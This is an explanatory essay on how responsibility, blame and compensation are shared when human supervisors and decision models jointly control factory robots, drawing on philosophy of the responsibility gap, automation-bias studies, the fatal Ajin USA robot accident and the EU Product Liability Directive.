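Even a system with a sound assurance case can injure someone, and it is hard to say who answers for the injury when a person and a decision model made the choice together. One proposal for manufacturing is to give the person's decision and the machine's decision each a weight, and to have the two share responsibility for the consequences. But a weight could mean how much each influenced the result, how much blame each deserves, or how much of the damage each has to pay for, and settling one of these does not settle the others.

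### What a weight can measure

In this invented example, the delivery robot waits at the entrance to the pickers' aisle. Its decision model rates how likely the aisle is to be clear, from 0 to 1, and a supervisor watching a screen does the same. The robot enters if the combined score is at least 0.7:

*score = 0.8 × model's rating + 0.2 × supervisor's rating*

The model gives entering a safety score of 0.9. The supervisor, who thinks there is a boot behind a pallet, gives it 0.1. The combined score is 0.74, so the robot enters and breaks a picker's ankle.

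The supervisor could not have changed this decision, despite having a fifth of the weight in the formula, because even a rating of 0 would have produced a score of 0.72. With this formula, the supervisor can change the result only when the model's rating lies between 0.625 and 0.875. A factory can measure a supervisor's real influence by recalculating its logged decisions with the opposite answer from the supervisor. If only 12 decisions in 1,000 would change, the supervisor decides about 1% of cases.

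Blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done. A supplier that knew the model often missed people on the floor and told nobody would deserve most of the blame. If a manager allowed two seconds for each check to save wages, the manager would deserve some of it, even though the formula gives the manager no weight. A supervisor who typed 1 without looking would also be at fault, even though the robot would have entered anyway.

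Compensation works differently. Suppose the picker has lost €20,000 in wages and medical costs. Nobody can collect 80% of that from software, but the law can make a manufacturer or an insurer pay all of it, even if it was not to blame.

Juries sometimes assign fault in percentages. *Shook Secures Trial Victory for Daimler Truck North America in Novel Case* (2026), written by the manufacturer's lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, describes a trial over a death involving a truck without a driver-assistance system. After hearing what each party had done, the jury assigned 85% of the fault to the driver and his employer, 15% to the person who died and none to the manufacturer. An engineer who chooses 0.8 and 0.2 before anyone switches the robot on cannot know what each party will do.

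### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine follows a learned policy, there may be nobody to blame for what it does. He reasoned that blaming the machine makes no sense, and that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they have enough control over the machine and can foresee how it will behave. The makers and users of a machine that keeps learning cannot predict its behaviour well enough to meet that condition, so it is unfair to blame them.

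Robert Sparrow reached a similar result for weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks soldiers who are trying to surrender. Neither the programmers nor the commanding officer chose the attack, and the programmers may have warned that the weapon could act unexpectedly. The weapon cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

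One reply is that designers can foresee more than this argument allows. The engineer who trained the delivery robot cannot predict which picker it will hit, but can predict that a learned planner will sometimes act oddly near people. An engineer who releases the robot without a separate stopping system accepts that risk. Trentesaux and Rault (2017), in *Designing Ethical Cyber-Physical Industrial Systems*, urge researchers to consider that they may be responsible if a system they design causes an accident. The reply is weaker when the engineer took every known precaution.

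It often makes more sense to hold the employer responsible. A factory's owner decides whether to install the robot, controls the building and keeps the profit, so it is reasonable to ask them to accept responsibility in advance. A company can also be at fault when no single employee did much wrong, for example when ten people each skip a small check that they thought somebody else was doing. The company can pay, apologise and change its procedures, though fining the company may let a manager who cut the training budget go unpunished.

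These replies narrow the gap but do not close it. After an accident that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, perhaps nobody deserves blame, just as nobody does when lightning strikes a warehouse. The injured picker still needs money, and the law can provide it without finding anyone at fault.

### Can a machine take a share?

In *Sharing Moral Responsibility with Robots* (2008), Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic and Daniel Persson treat responsibility as a way to regulate a system of people and machines. People assign each part a task, check whether it performs the task and correct it if it doesn't. In this functional sense, a person detector can be responsible for finding people, and engineers hold it responsible by retraining it or restricting its use.

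Deborah Johnson argues in *Computer Systems* (2006) that computers cannot be moral agents, because they lack the mental states from which people form intentions. She still considers them part of the moral world, rather than neutral tools, because designers and users build their own purposes into them. An inquiry into what a robot did should therefore lead back to those people.

The two positions are compatible for most practical purposes, since both allow an investigator to conclude that the detector failed at its task and needs correction. They conflict if someone subtracts the machine's share of responsibility from everyone else's. If the model is assigned 80% of the responsibility for the broken ankle, the supplier, the manager and the supervisor have only 20% to divide among them, and most of the responsibility lies with a model that cannot pay compensation or apologise. A factory can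 avoid this by using the machine's share only to decide what needs repair, and dividing all the blame and cost among people and companies.

Dividing the decision into stages helps to find those people. *A Decision-Making Model for Ethical (Ro)bots*, by Alaieri and Vellino, describes ten stages, including setting the goal, collecting and analysing information, predicting and evaluating consequences, and acting. In the aisle, the model's rating of 0.9 went wrong when the software analysed the camera image, which points to whoever trained and tested it. Somebody at the factory or the supplier chose the threshold of 0.7, which belongs to the evaluation of risk. Alaieri and Vellino note that the task is harder with self-learning machines, because an explanation has to include the experiences that shaped the choice.

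They also hold that if a human controls the ethically critical step, it is clear who is responsible. This depends heavily on what "controls" means. A form could accurately list the supervisor in the example as having taken part in the decision, even if the supervisor did not control it.

### How operators take the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem a *moral crumple zone* in an article of that name (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can likewise absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

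This often happens because automation handles the routine work and leaves the rare, difficult moments to a person who has had little practice. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but the cockpit's design and their dependence on automation had helped put them in that position.

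Observers seem to judge people more harshly than machines when the two share a decision and both make mistakes. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports how people assigned blame for imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, they blamed the person more.

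Experiments on supervision suggest that operators' mistakes are partly predictable. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one.

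*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment closer to the burning factory. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, guiding half of them badly on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in. Some may have assumed that researchers would not put them in danger, so the result could overstate how readily people would follow a robot in a real fire. If workers are nearly as obedient, they will follow a robot's evacuation advice even when it is bad.

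### What oversight needs

A supervisor needs time to check a decision, information that the model has not already filtered, authority to overrule the model, and enough skill to know when to do so. A factory can test whether its supervisors have each of these.

If twelve robots each send a supervisor 20 requests for checks an hour, the supervisor has 15 seconds for each. If checking the camera image properly takes 25 seconds, the supervisor can do at most 144 of the 240 checks properly, even without a break. The supervisor cannot make up the difference by concentrating harder, but adding staff or reducing the number of requests would help.

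If the screen shows only "aisle clear, 90%", the supervisor can do little except agree. A raw image gives the supervisor an independent basis for disagreeing, especially if they answer before seeing the model's rating.

Supervisors need authority in practice as well as in their job description. In the aisle example, the formula removes that authority, and a stop button that overrides the score would restore it. A bonus for on-time deliveries could undermine it again by discouraging supervisors from pressing the button. Supervisors also need regular practice at taking over, because skill fades without use.

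A factory can test a supervisor's oversight most directly by mixing recordings with known errors into the normal stream of requests, without letting the answers control a real robot. If the supervisor catches 20 out of 50, this safeguard fails more often than it works, and the factory should change the arrangement before it disciplines anyone. From December 2027, the AI Act will require suppliers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can interpret the output, override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Where a factory cannot provide those conditions, it should record the decision as made by the software under the employer's responsibility, without the supervisor's name.

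### A death in a robot cell

Most fatal robot accidents have involved much simpler machines. Fortune (2023) reports that 41 US workers were killed in robot-related incidents, the vast majority during maintenance. One well-documented death happened on 18 June 2016 at Ajin USA, a car parts maker in Cusseta, Alabama.

The plant's robots welded dashboard parts inside gated cells. Welding dust settled on the sensors, and workers routinely went in to wipe them. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Decision and Order*, the company's written procedure required everyone who entered to hang a personal lock on the open gate. Opening the gate shut off the robots, and the locks kept anyone from closing it.

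That day, a sensor fault stopped a machine. Two supervisors and several other employees went into the cell, and none of them used a lock. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker who had been there about three months, also went in to help. A robot started and crushed her against another machine while she stood about half a metre from her supervisor. She died the next morning.

Investigators obtained security footage of the hour before the accident. In the last 15 minutes, it showed five other entries without locks, each with a supervisor present who did nothing to stop it. They also had company emails in which a senior manager warned colleagues in 2014 that some managers condoned the practice. The safety manager repeated the warning in November 2015 and again in May 2016, six weeks before Elsea's death.

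The company pleaded guilty to wilfully violating a safety standard. A court ordered it to pay a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and $1 million to Elsea's estate, and put it on probation for three years with an outside safety auditor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. In a separate case, a judge upheld about $1.3 million of the roughly $2.5 million in penalties that OSHA had proposed, according to OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023). OSHA had also cited two staffing agencies, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016).

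A formula based on influence would unjustly give Elsea a large share of the responsibility, because she entered the cell without a lock and would have lived if she had stayed outside. The footage and emails show that she did what her supervisors were doing in front of her, and that managers had known about the habit for nearly two years. There was no responsibility gap either, because the robot had no learned policy and the company failed to enforce its own rule. If a learned controller had decided when to restart the robot, investigators would also have had to examine the controller's supplier, but the company would have had the same duty to enforce the use of locks.

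Wanda Holbrook died in a Michigan car-parts plant in 2015 when a robot entered the section where she was working, according to the lawsuit described by Courthouse News. Food Manufacturing reports that the plant was not using lockout and was fined $7,000. Holbrook's husband sued five companies that had made or installed the equipment. Such suits target equipment makers partly because US workers' compensation laws generally prevent families from suing the employer for negligence. A judge released one robot maker in 2019 because none of its machines had been involved, and the installer Flex-N-Gate in 2021 because state law blocked the negligence claims, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*.

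### Who has to pay

In the EU, manufacturers have been liable for defective products since the 1980s, even if nobody can prove that they were careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, updates those rules for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old directive still covers earlier products, so a delivery robot sold in November 2026 generally stays under it.

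The European Union's new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and an AI developer as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This largely answers Matthias on compensation, since a manufacturer can no longer avoid liability simply because it could not predict what the robot would learn.

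A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence fails if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update that was still under the manufacturer's control. Being able to send updates counts as control.

| What made the robot unsafe | Who can be liable as a manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Its detector missed kneeling people from the start | The robot's maker and the detector's maker |
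| The maker sent a faulty update | The robot's maker |
| It learned to cut corners from forklift drivers | The robot's maker, if it still controls the software |
| The factory retrained it without the maker's consent and substantially increased the risk | The factory |
| The factory built the robot for its own use | The factory |

The injured person doesn't have to work out each party's share of the blame. If the robot that broke the picker's ankle was defective and the supervisor was also careless, the manufacturer still owes the picker the full €20,000, because another party's contribution to the accident does not reduce its liability. The manufacturer may try to recover some of it from others under national law. A court may reduce the amount if the picker was also at fault. But under the preamble, a machine user's lapse in concentration is foreseeable, so a manufacturer has to design for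 it and cannot rely on a warning label.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to private property and data. It does not cover discrimination or a breach of privacy by itself, so a worker whose error rate appears on a canteen screen would have to rely on data protection or employment law. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defence may matter for learned policies. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who write for companies' defence counsel, report that countries may restrict the defence and that Finland excludes it.

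Each country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. According to Lanphear and colleagues, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by September. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so workers in countries that miss the deadline may have a weaker claim for a while.

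National law still governs claims based on someone's carelessness, such as a claim against a consultant who set the threshold at 0.7. The European Commission proposed rules in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove when AI is involved, but withdrew them in 2025. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want them back, while a leading centre-right member says that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. The Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but it gives an injured worker no right to damages.

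### What a log has to show

Under the new directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose it, or if the product lacks a logging function that the law requires. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can contest these presumptions.

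The Ajin case shows how much a recording can matter. Besides Elsea's own entry, the agency cited twelve sets of lockout violations. Five were based on the security video, and the company stopped disputing that they had happened. The other seven were based on workers' statements or testimony, and the judge upheld three and dismissed four. One worker was no longer sure whether the investigator had let him check his statement before he signed it.

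For the robot in the aisle, a useful log would contain more than the robot's movements:

| Record | Question it helps a court answer |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings and the model's rating, on one shared clock | Did the system register the person? |
| Software versions and settings, and who changed them | Did the maker or the factory control the part that failed? |
| What the supervisor saw, for how long, and the answer | Could the supervisor have noticed the boot? |
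| The result if the supervisor had answered differently | Did the supervisor's decision matter? |
| Earlier near misses and warnings, and what managers did | What did the company already know? |

The last three rows protect operators. A log from Ajin's cell that recorded only the gate and the robots would have shown a worker entering without a lock, but not the supervisors watching or the emails managers had ignored. The ethical controller described earlier has a similar gap, since it records how it reached a decision only when it has run a simulation.

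A claim can also fail because of timing. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep the record of safety decisions for only one year. A picker who sues after two years may find the most important data gone, so a lawyer or union should ask the factory to preserve them right after the accident. Someone must also be able to show that nobody altered the file, for instance by using a copy that an outside body received at the time.

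Recording how long a supervisor looks at each image creates performance data that a manager might misuse. A factory could encrypt these records, delete them after a fixed period if nothing happens, and require the employer and a workers' representative to unlock them together after an accident. The period should be long enough to cover injuries that people notice late, such as a strain that develops over months, but a longer period means keeping more data about supervisors who have done nothing wrong.
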